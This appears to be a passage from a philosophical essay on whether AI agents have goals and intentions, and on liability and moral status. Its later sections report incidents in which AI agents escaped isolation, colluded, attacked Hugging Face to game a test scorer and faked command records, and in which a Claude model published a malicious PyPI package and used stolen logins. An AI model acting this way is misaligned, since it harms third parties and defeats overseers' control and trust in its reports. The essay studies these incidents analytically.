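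If the agent's goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped. The critic gives the wall a high value, but the critic doesn't choose the moves, so its estimates are not a goal representation that steers the agent. The actor may have no such representation either, because a tendency to go right can take the agent to the end of every level even if nothing in the agent represents that end. Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries also applies here, since we might count the critic as part of the agent or as part of its training equipment.

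Langosco and colleagues define the agent's goal by its behaviour. Their test compares how probable a path would be if the system were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the system were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, a system that went to its goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this test, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck had a probability of 0.0674. The test distinguishes a competent mistake from a breakdown well. It identifies goals of Dung's minimal kind, but doesn't show whether anything inside the system represents a destination.

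It seems best to say that running right had the function of getting the coin, while the agent's own aim, if it had one, was something else. Pietroski's kimu are similar. Their climbing keeps them away from predators, but they seem to be after the colour red. The same distinction applies to the effect of the randomly placed coins, which changed what the agent went towards but not the function of its running.

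### When training leaves the goal open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem generally. If two objectives favour the same behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that guarantees only good performance on one may produce a capable agent that pursues the other. Success in the training situations would not reveal which objective the agent pursues.

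The goal an agent pursues in a new situation depends partly on which features it learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more than colour for agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes. Training rewarded a combination of colour and shape in both studies, so reward history alone doesn't predict which of the two an agent will pursue.

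Brown and Young compared 108 agents, most of which had learned to pursue one object and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and found its choices fairly consistent. When they scored each object using some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. After learning to pursue the second object, agents were still attracted to features of the first, even when those features no longer brought any reward.

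That raises a difficulty for function-based accounts, similar to the one about old wing patterns in moths. An agent might still head for crosses because it was once rewarded for reaching them, even though nothing has rewarded it for doing so during 3 million further steps of training. The attraction has lost its function if only recent selection counts, but still has it if the original learning counts. The agent behaves the same either way, and someone who wants to predict its behaviour needs to know about both stages. The same could be true of language models, whose developers also train them in stages with different objectives.

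### Copies, lucky weights and present use

People often make exact copies of trained networks, which they cannot do with a trained dog. A fresh copy has never received a reward, but the original's learning still explains what the copy does. Butlin already counts a system as an agent even if its engineers stop it from learning after training. Millikan's theory suits copies even better, because on her account functions belong to things reproduced from earlier things that succeeded.

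It is harder to explain why the mimic should be different. A copied file and a set of training examples can both carry the results of DQN's learning to a new machine. Butlin's answer must be that the file preserves what DQN learned from the consequences of its moves, while the mimic learned only from how well it matched the examples. Their histories do differ in this way, but if the two machines would make the same choice in every situation, it is fair to ask why that difference should decide which one counts as acting.

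Suppose someone fills a network with random numbers and happens to get exactly DQN's weights. The network plays as well as DQN from the start, but on Butlin's view it isn't an agent, and he accepts that Swampman isn't one either. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues for requiring learning, using the example of a simple program that defends a line against an attacker, who shows an arrow before each move. The program learns what the arrows mean by being rewarded for successful blocks. It doesn't represent reasons or intentions. Räz argues that an agent needs control over what it does, and that control passes from the designers to the program through learning.

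This helps explain why a robot with a pre-programmed route is not an agent, since its designer chose the route. It is less persuasive about the lucky network, because no designer chose its moves. The network might also soon acquire a history. If it kept learning as it played, Shea could say that its successes gave it tasks. If someone had generated thousands of random networks and kept this one because it won, Garson could say that differential retention gave it a function, even if its weights never changed again.

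*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines agency by a present ability: an agent can model the results of its possible actions. A chance duplicate of R-Max would be an agent immediately, since it could look ahead as well as the original. DQN apparently would not be one, despite its learning, because it stores the values of actions but not their results. Butlin objects that theories based on what happens at the moment of choice have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning about its next output. A defender of the present-ability view can accept that neither is an agent. The disagreement is therefore about whether behaving instrumentally is enough for agency, or whether the system must also represent the results of its behaviour.

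*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes taking a system's functions from how people use it, rather than from its past training or present abilities. One attraction is that present use still sets a standard, so a part that stops contributing to what people use the system for is malfunctioning and not just playing a different role. The proposal also suits researchers who study a model's internal states to predict failures, because they usually care about the tasks people now give it rather than what its training rewarded.

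On this proposal, the CoinRun agent has the function of getting coins if someone uses it to get coins, and then running past one is a failure. If someone else uses an identical copy to test whether levels can be completed, the same run is a success. The lucky network would get a function as soon as somebody used it, and a copy that nobody used would have none. This is a sensible way to talk about tools, but the proposal was meant to explain what a system's internal states represent, and it does not explain why the agent runs right. The agent's training explains that, and also why it keeps running right whatever its user wants. A hammer also has the function that people use it for, so a function of this kind can't be what makes something an agent.

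## Whether language models have intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's words have no meaning, partly on the grounds that language models lack intentions. If models do lack intentions, an intention-based account implies that a model never searches the web *in order to* find something, whatever its training rewarded. If models have intentions, function-based and intention-based accounts may agree about much of what models do, as they agree about most deliberate human acts.

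The philosopher Iwan Williams examines the question in *Intention-like representations in language models?* and explains the argument in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. Williams thinks that people often deny or assume that models have intentions without offering much evidence. The paper collects five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions, and relies on Bratman for the last two:

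- *Directive function* is the job of bringing about what the state represents, which Shea's directive states also have.
- *Distality* is distance in time. People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in 30 years.
- *Abstraction* is lack of detail. Someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having any particular job in mind.
- *Commitment* means settling on one of several incompatible options and not reopening the question without a reason.
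- *Planning* means that the intention prompts a search for means and rules out conflicting plans.

A state could have some of these properties and lack others, or have them to different degrees. Williams therefore suspects that the question has no clear yes-or-no answer.

### Vectors that set a task

Williams looks for these properties in two kinds of internal state. The first comes from work by Eric Todd and colleagues on how models pick up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will usually continue with "down". To find the state responsible, Todd and colleagues identified the model's most important components for a task, averaged each component's output over many examples, and added the averages to get a *function vector* (Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*).

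The researchers then gave the model the word "common", with no examples, and inserted the vector for opposites while the model processed the word. The model produced "rare". Other vectors made it translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries. A function vector therefore seems to specify a task and make the model perform it. It is also fairly abstract, because the same vector produces different words for different inputs.

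*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) makes it less clear how abstract these vectors are. The researchers compared vectors for the same concept in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that they were nearly at right angles, which means they had very little in common. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word has much the same intention whether she says it aloud or ticks a box. The researchers also found other vectors that represented concepts more consistently across formats, so the state that drives the behaviour may not be the one that represents the task most abstractly.

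### A rhyme chosen before the line

Williams's second kind of state comes from research published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether Claude chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, or chose it first and wrote the line to lead up to it.

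To find out, they replaced parts of the model with simpler components trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. This let them trace how *features*, internal elements that each seem to represent something, influenced one another. An *output feature* makes a particular output more likely. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had produced any of the second. Williams agreed with the interviewer on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that suppressing the feature made "rabbit" an unlikely ending. The feature also influenced the words leading up to the ending.

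The effect on those words matters because it means the state is guiding the model towards a result, whereas a state that affected only the last word might just be a stored suggestion for that word. *What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in other models. Adding a vector at the end of the preceding line changed the rhyme, for example to one ending in "-ight", and also changed the words leading up to it. A similar intervention could change a model's answer to a question. The effect appeared in models with only a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so if selecting a word in advance is enough for an intention, even quite small models have intentions.

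Other evidence of planning is weaker because it comes from *probes*, small separate programs that learn to predict something from a model's internal activity. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* reports that probes could predict the length of an answer, choices in a story and the model's confidence before the model began to answer. But the request often makes such things predictable. For example, a request for a recipe will get a longer answer than a request for the name of a capital city. A probe can find this information in the model's activity even if the model never uses it to guide its answer.

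A similar problem affects *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness*, in which a language model moved through a grid towards a goal. A probe of the model's internal activity identified the contents of each square with about 70 per cent accuracy, as well as the approximate locations of the model and its goal. This doesn't show that the model intended to reach the goal, because a spectator with no interest in reaching it could represent the same information.

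Models can also represent a word without being about to say it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models either to think about a word or not to think about it. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but in some recent models the representation had faded by the last stage of processing, so it presumably did not push them towards saying the word. To show that a representation is part of a plan, researchers need to change it and see whether the output changes too.

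### Two rhymes at once

Williams's verdicts on the two kinds of state are as follows:

| Property | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Some evidence, with complications | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | Fairly good evidence | Fairly good evidence |
| Abstraction | Fairly good evidence | Fairly good evidence |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | The research did not look for it | Fairly good evidence |

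The evidence for distality covers outputs at least ten tokens ahead, which is enough to plan a line of verse but not to plan for retirement.

The "rabbit" feature causes a certain output, but on theories like Millikan's, causing that output is its directive function only if earlier features of this kind persisted because they had such effects. Initial training rewards a model only for predicting existing text, so the model's tendency to push towards a later word could be a side effect of predicting well. Training that rewards what the model itself writes might give the feature a directive function. Williams concludes that some models may have states with such functions while others have states that merely cause the same outputs.

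A model may also represent intentions that are not its own. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models infer what sort of person would have written a text, and that the aims they attribute to this person shape how they continue it. An actor can represent a murderer's intention without intending to kill anyone, but this representation does not lead to a murder. If a model sends an email because it represents an author who wants to send one, it is much harder to say that the aim belongs only to the imagined author.

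The case that language models have intentions is weakest on commitment. When Claude reached the end of the first line, features for "rabbit", "habit" and other rhymes were all active and influenced what came next. The model also selects each word with some randomness, so it might end the second line with "rabbit" on most attempts and "habit" on others. Williams says that such features bias the model towards an outcome but do not commit it to one. Researchers might yet find a state that does commit it, but Williams suspects that the difference goes deeper, because these networks always have many features active at once.

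Bratman describes a video-game player who aims at two targets, one with each hand, knowing that he cannot hit both. On Bratman's account, the states that guide the player's hands represent goals but are not intentions. Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" resemble these states, since a line of verse cannot end with both words, and they too may represent goals without being intentions.

Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B, and that it affects how they carry out Plan A. For example, a woman driving to the beach might take the road past a lake in case the beach is full. "Habit" might influence a line that ends in "rabbit" in the same way. But the woman has settled on the beach, and would go to the lake only if that plan failed. Nobody has yet shown that Claude settles on "rabbit" in this way. One could test this by making "habit" a slightly better ending after the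 line has begun. A model that had settled on "rabbit" should usually keep to it, just as the woman would keep driving to the beach if she heard the lake was a little warmer than she had thought.

In a summary on PhilPeople, Williams calls the result mixed, saying that models have states that are like intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. In a later paper, *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams and five colleagues distinguish three kinds of intention that people have thought necessary for making art and suggest that some models may have all three.

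An intention-based theory therefore does not automatically exclude language models. The "rabbit" feature comes close to what Searle requires, although there is no evidence that it also represents itself as a cause. The feature does not seem to meet Bratman's stricter standard.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Researchers can also look for intentions without examining a system's internal states. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask what an agent would do if a result were certain to happen without its help. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

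Their formal definition uses causal models, which show how an agent's decision affects other things and how those things affect its *utility*, a number for how good the result is for the agent. Suppose the agent follows a policy π but could have followed another policy, π̂. Leaving out a refinement for chance events, the agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes *Y* if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when *Y* turns out as it would under π

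and no smaller set of outcomes meets this condition.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £10,000, the garage was worth £4,000 to Bob, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is worth 10,000 − 4,000 = £6,000 to him, and not starting it is worth nothing. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, not starting the fire would be worth £10,000. That is more than £6,000, so Bob intends to get the money. If something were going to destroy the car anyway, not starting the fire would still be worth nothing, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also make not starting the fire worth £10,000, but guaranteeing the money alone is enough, so the last condition excludes the car.

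This calculation uses Bob's own beliefs and values. Since researchers can rarely examine these in a machine, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it benefits. The behavioural test resembles the devaluation test for rats, except that the experimenter provides the outcome whatever the agent does, instead of making it worthless.

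By this test, the CoinRun agent that ran past displaced coins did not intend to get the coin, but agents trained with coins in varied places did. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, that the user might be having a heart attack and asked whether the user should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added to the prompt that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By their definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

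They also report a case in which the test gives the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for. Words added to a prompt can change an answer by guaranteeing an outcome or by changing what the request seems to be, and the test alone cannot distinguish between these effects.

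Davidson's climber is also a problem for the behavioural test. If someone else had already taken the other man's weight, the climber would not have become nervous and loosened his grip, so the test seems to imply that he loosened it in order to be rid of the weight. Ward and colleagues could answer that loosening his grip was not a decision, but they would then need another way to identify decisions.

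Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test also applies very widely. A thermostat leaves the heating off if something else keeps the room warm, so it could count as intending to warm the room. They think the definition suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. But even a system that passes the test consistently may have a large stock of learned responses instead of a state that specifies the result. The test can support the claim that a system has an explicit intention, but it does not identify the state that specifies the result.

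### Internal states or behaviour first

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask separately whether language models have representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the main conditions for having representations on several theories, including teleosemantics. They leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. They also point out that there is less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but researchers can examine everything inside a model.

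Friedman and Duede doubt that this access helps as much as it seems to, and call methods that look inside models "too fragile" for the purpose. A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect. In the Othello research, results differed greatly depending on whether the squares were described as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. One probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true failed when the sentences contained "not". Later research has overcome many such problems.

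Friedman and Duede's main objection is that several mental states may fit the same internal evidence. For example, a lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. What she accepts guides what she says in court, much as a belief would. To tell acceptance from belief, we would have to see whether she still treats the client as innocent after the trial or when more is at stake. They argue that probes are too coarse to make this distinction in a model. They say researchers should instead vary a model's instructions, its prompts, its tools and how much of the conversation it can use, then see what stays the same.

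They compare this to research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists had studied the fishes' nervous systems using signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produced much narrower signals. When they used narrow signals in the laboratory, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

This is a good reason to study behaviour before deciding what to look for inside a model. It is a weaker reason to distrust the rhyme experiments, which change an internal state and observe what the model then writes. Those experiments cover only rhyming couplets, which cannot show whether a model keeps to a plan when circumstances change. Behavioural evidence also has gaps, as GPT-4's refusal to translate the instructions shows, and evidence from inside the model could help fill them. Friedman and Duede want to combine both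 kinds of evidence, so they disagree with Goldstein and Levinstein mainly about which should come first.

### Motives in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this written reasoning is another kind of evidence. Investigators relied on it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to obtain a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

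The investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. Other agents hoped to find solutions to their own tasks or to obtain passwords and equipment that they could share.

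It would have been hard to work this out from the agents' behaviour alone. Within hours they had found a way to calculate any flag, and submitting the right one would have earned full marks. An observer who knew this would wonder why they went on to attack another company. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test assumes that the observer and the agent have the same beliefs about the situation, which was not true here.

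The transcripts also contain better evidence of commitment than the rhyming couplet does. One agent assigned other agents to three ways of making a flag it had obtained by cheating look legitimate: replacing the target program, altering the records and tampering with the scoring. During the attack, it had agents look for a link between Hugging Face's computers and the target program. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Bratman would expect someone with an intention to behave this way, keeping an end fixed, looking for means and giving up a means that fails. Writing may help a model to do this even if none of its internal features amounts to a commitment, because the model rereads its plan as it decides on the next step.

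Written reasoning can still misrepresent why a model acts, just as people can be wrong about why they act. Friedman and Duede cite evidence that models' reports about what they have done are often misleading. In this case, the agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain faked command results. But they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which makes it less likely that they wrote it for show.

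The investigators also had to rely on summaries, because the transcripts were too long to read in full. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one summary failed to make clear that an agent had given malicious code a harmless description.

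An accurate statement of an agent's aim does not explain how the agent came to have it. Many agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help the others. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. That might explain the inclination, but the investigation did not cover training, and METR could not run the main model involved. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR calls for outside experts to have access to both the models and their training data. These experts could then test whether training rewarded collaboration, and whether that is why the agents now help one another, even when their written reasoning gives a different explanation.

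## Responsibility and moral status without intentions

If training rewarded OpenAI's agents for collaborating, that would help explain why so many of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not show that the agents were to blame. People usually decide how much to blame someone by considering what that person wanted, knew or ignored, and criminal liability often depends on the same things.

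The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that influenced criminal law in many American states, ranks four states of mind. Suppose a builder throws a brick off a roof and it hits someone:

- He acts *purposely* if he threw it in order to hit them.
- He acts *knowingly* if he only wanted to get rid of the brick but was practically certain that it would hit them.
- He acts *recklessly* if he knew there was a serious risk of hitting someone and threw it anyway.
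- He acts *negligently* if the risk never occurred to him but should have.

Only purpose requires an intention to hit anyone, but knowledge and recklessness also depend on what the builder had in mind. Negligence depends on whether he acted as a reasonable person would have, and most serious crimes require more than negligence.

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) suggests why intentions matter so much to responsibility. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they were trying to help you or didn't care about you, but you will resent it far more if they didn't care. On this view, blame responds to the ill will or indifference that an act expresses.

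Behaviour can have a function without expressing an attitude. The function of the *Photuris* firefly's reply is to mislead males, but the firefly has no attitude towards them that we could resent. If the women of Venice misled people by enlarging their pupils, they could not have known that they were misleading anyone, and it would be unfair to blame them. A person can also be to blame for an act with no history of success, such as a first attempt at poisoning.

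A history of rewards may instead show that somebody else is to blame. Suppose a dog snaps at visitors because snapping has made them back away. We don't hold the dog morally responsible, but we might blame an owner who watched it learn this and did nothing.

### Risky agents without intentions

A law that requires a guilty state of mind may leave nobody liable for what a machine does. In the United States, for example, a senator who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction for the senator, the company's staff may not have known about the statement. If the chatbot doesn't know anything either, the senator may have no case.

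Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that rules of this kind could make the use of AI programs immune from liability. They hold that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, and propose objective standards, which assess conduct regardless of what the agent had in mind. They would apply these to the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use the programs, so that companies bear the cost of the risks they impose.

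Copyright is one of their examples. A court would ask whether the company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, rather than whether each output infringes someone's copyright. If the company had done enough, its practices would count as fair use.

This proposal is attractive mainly because a court need not decide whether a model has intentions. A company can take too little care regardless of whether its model plans a harmful act or produces it automatically.

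But the proposal works only if there is a person or company to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan raises this difficulty in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years the law has recognised persons that are not human, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted or replaced. An AI agent may act when no identifiable human is in such a position. Rajagopalan does not conclude that AI agents should be legal persons, since that status alone would not make the law enforceable. The difficulty is serious for a program released anonymously, but much less so for a model running on a known company's computers.

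Objective standards may also leave out a difference that matters to victims. Suppose one sales program misreads a table and quotes the wrong price, while another represents the right price internally but quotes a lower one to secure a sale. The companies may have taken equal care, but only the second program's customer has suffered something like fraud.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, offer a way to keep this distinction by proposing factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents kept to goals and developed strategies. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability. A court using such methods could find that a program's false statement was intentional for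 purposes of fraud law and still make the company pay.

Designers face the same problem before any case reaches a court. *Law-Following AI* (2025) argues that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them, and considers designing agents to obey the law. To design an agent that never commits fraud, engineers must decide what would count as fraud by a program. Ayres and Balkin's approach seems better for deciding who should prevent and pay for most harms, but it does not define fraud by a program.

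### Reckless models and a foreseeable attack

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to obtain a secret from a fictional company. It read that someone at the company regularly installed a software package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model published a malicious package there under that name. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

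Anthropic called this reckless, meaning that the model was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of its task. This definition describes a tendency in the model's behaviour, whereas recklessness in criminal law also requires awareness of the risk.

There is some evidence that Mythos 5 was aware that its actions might affect real systems. Early on, the model wrote that PyPI's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". It then wrote that uploading malicious software to the real PyPI would not be okay, but decided that the internet was probably simulated. The researchers also interrupted copies of the run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on the upload, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it hardly ever acknowledged this.

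Anthropic took the earlier answers to suggest that the model "knowingly took actions that might be harmful". But asking whether someone is aware of a risk can make them aware of it, as when someone asks a builder whether anybody might be standing below. Whether the builder is reckless also depends on what he knows when he throws the brick. If Mythos 5 no longer represented the risk when it published the package, its conduct was closer to negligence. The assessment also calls the model's view of its situation negligent, because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

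Many courts would treat a person who avoided such tests on purpose as having known the truth. The researchers found no sign that Mythos 5 misread the evidence intentionally. However, it gave contradictory answers when they pressed it, and was more willing to admit possible harm when told its answer would be private.

A further experiment resembles the devaluation test for rats: the researchers changed one fact and watched for a change in behaviour. Just before the model committed to the upload, they edited the transcript so that PyPI looked more obviously real. The model's output then stated that PyPI might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, much as before. When they added a line stating that the site was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original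 route. A person who carried on when harm was likely and stopped only when it was certain would clearly be reckless.

The other models made different errors. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, which makes it doubtful that the original stop showed concern for others.

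Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal what it had done, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified records. People who hide their actions often know that they are doing wrong, so the lack of concealment is some evidence that the models did not know this. It does not rule out recklessness, since a driver who speeds openly is still reckless.

The researchers also asked whether training had encouraged Claude to interpret evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. They found examples of such reasoning in training records, but it did not become more common as training continued. If it had, a function theorist could have said that it persisted because it helped models finish their tasks. We would then have known more about what the developers might have prevented, but not whether Mythos 5 was aware of a risk when it published the package.

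California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which followed in November, is mainly about the company's state of mind and conduct. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and deliberately left out or removed protections while experimenting with the models. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", meaning that a reasonable developer would have expected something like it, whether or not OpenAI's staff did.

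The complaint also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. To ignore a sign, a person must first notice it, so the phrase covers both recklessness and negligence.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Neither claim, as described, depends on what the agents intended. No court has yet ruled on them.

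The complaint does use the language of intention about the models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes its allegation that they "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This allegation supports the claim that the models were dangerous, but it does not place the blame on them. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

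OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This may be a fair objection to the state's choice of whom to sue, but it suggests that the danger was widely known. OpenAI could answer that knowing models sometimes misbehave is different from foreseeing that hundreds of them would attack another company together. The state's complaint reports that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the strength of that answer may depend largely on how many of those incidents came before July and how closely they resembled the attack.

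### Mattering for one's own sake

A corporation can be liable for harm even though it cannot suffer, and a newborn baby can suffer without being responsible for anything. Dung therefore distinguishes the capacity to act for moral reasons from *moral status*, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. A car has no moral status, so if you scratch a neighbour's car, you may wrong the neighbour but not the car.

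The dominant view is that moral status depends on *sentience*, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences. Most philosophers accept that sentience is enough for moral status, but fewer agree that it is necessary. David Chalmers has imagined "Vulcans", conscious beings who feel no pleasure or pain but still have projects they care about. It seems wrong to kill one for a trivial reason. If so, a being can have moral status without being sentient in this sense.

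Some philosophers go further and hold that agency could be enough without any consciousness. Long, Sebo and colleagues consider this possibility in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), alongside the possibility that AI systems will be conscious. The argument from agency runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything with sufficiently robust agency has moral status.
2. Some AI systems may soon have agency of that kind.
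3. So some AI systems may soon have moral status.

They use "robust agency" to mean more than moving towards a target. One version requires states that play the roles of beliefs, desires and intentions, while a more demanding one also requires an ability to reflect on those states. They think the possibility is realistic enough for AI companies to prepare for it, though they do not claim that either premise is certain.

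The first premise is harder to defend. Wanting something seems to give a being a stake in what happens, and we can act against what it wants whether or not it feels disappointed. Those who think only consciousness can ground moral status reply that nothing can go badly *for* a system that experiences nothing. When a fault makes Shea's toy machine stop in the wrong place, it misses its target, but we do not feel sorry for it. The Vulcans are conscious, so they do not settle the matter. Defenders of agency need a case in which an unconscious being cares about something, and their opponents will deny that it really cares.

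### Too many beings or too few

Many things would have moral status if having functions or simple goals were enough for it. Dung attributes minimal goal-directedness to every living thing, including bacteria, and to chess programs. On Shea's account, a plant that closes its flowers at night and a thermostat that keeps a room warm would have task functions. Butlin's stricter definition of agency requires learning, but it still covers DQN, the program that plays Atari games. If agency in Butlin's sense were enough for moral status, someone could create a million beings with moral status by copying the program.

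Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for any moral status based on agency, but not sufficient, because a being's interests may not matter *to it*. Basing interests on functions makes this problem worse, because helping an animal fulfil a function can harm it, as with the rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation. It is also unclear whether we would owe the CoinRun agent help in reaching the coin or a clear path past it.

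If we required human-like intentions for moral status, we might exclude many animals. Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, and few animals could meet Bratman's standard of settling on a plan and fitting other plans around it. Dung lists only humans and "perhaps intelligent animals" as examples of beings that act for reasons in the demanding sense. A mouse in pain or a human baby would fail such a test.

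This is an objection to the view that intentions are *necessary* for moral status. Someone who thinks they are sufficient but not necessary can still say that the mouse matters because it suffers. The more demanding standard then affects only which unconscious beings, if any, also matter.

An intermediate standard might be goal-directed control, which the rat shows when it stops pressing for food that would make it sick. Such control seems closer than a stored habit to having something at stake. But the program R-Max also has it, and hardly anyone would think it wrong to switch R-Max off.

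Dung also considers whether the ability to plan far ahead might matter. A being with this ability can have long-term goals, and death may be bad partly because it frustrates them. Planning might therefore affect whether it is wrong to kill a being that already has moral status. But a goal does not matter more just because it lies further in the future, so planning alone may not give a being moral status.

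The other ability is reflection. Jonathan Birch has suggested that a being's interests could matter if it can examine and endorse them. Dung explains that a being comes to care about its interests by doing this, which might be why they matter morally. Dung does not commit to the view that agency is enough for moral status, but argues that moral status based on agency would most plausibly require this kind.

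Dogs and small children seem to care about things without first reflecting on them. Reflection may be a sophisticated form of caring that depends on a simpler one, and the simpler one may require feeling. A language model, by contrast, could write that it has examined its goals and endorses them without caring about anything, because many people have written such sentences in the text it was trained on. Researchers would need to find out whether these statements affect what the model does later, for example whether it gives up a goal after writing that it rejects that goal. Even if they did, someone who thinks that moral status requires consciousness would still ask whether the model feels anything when it fails to achieve a goal.
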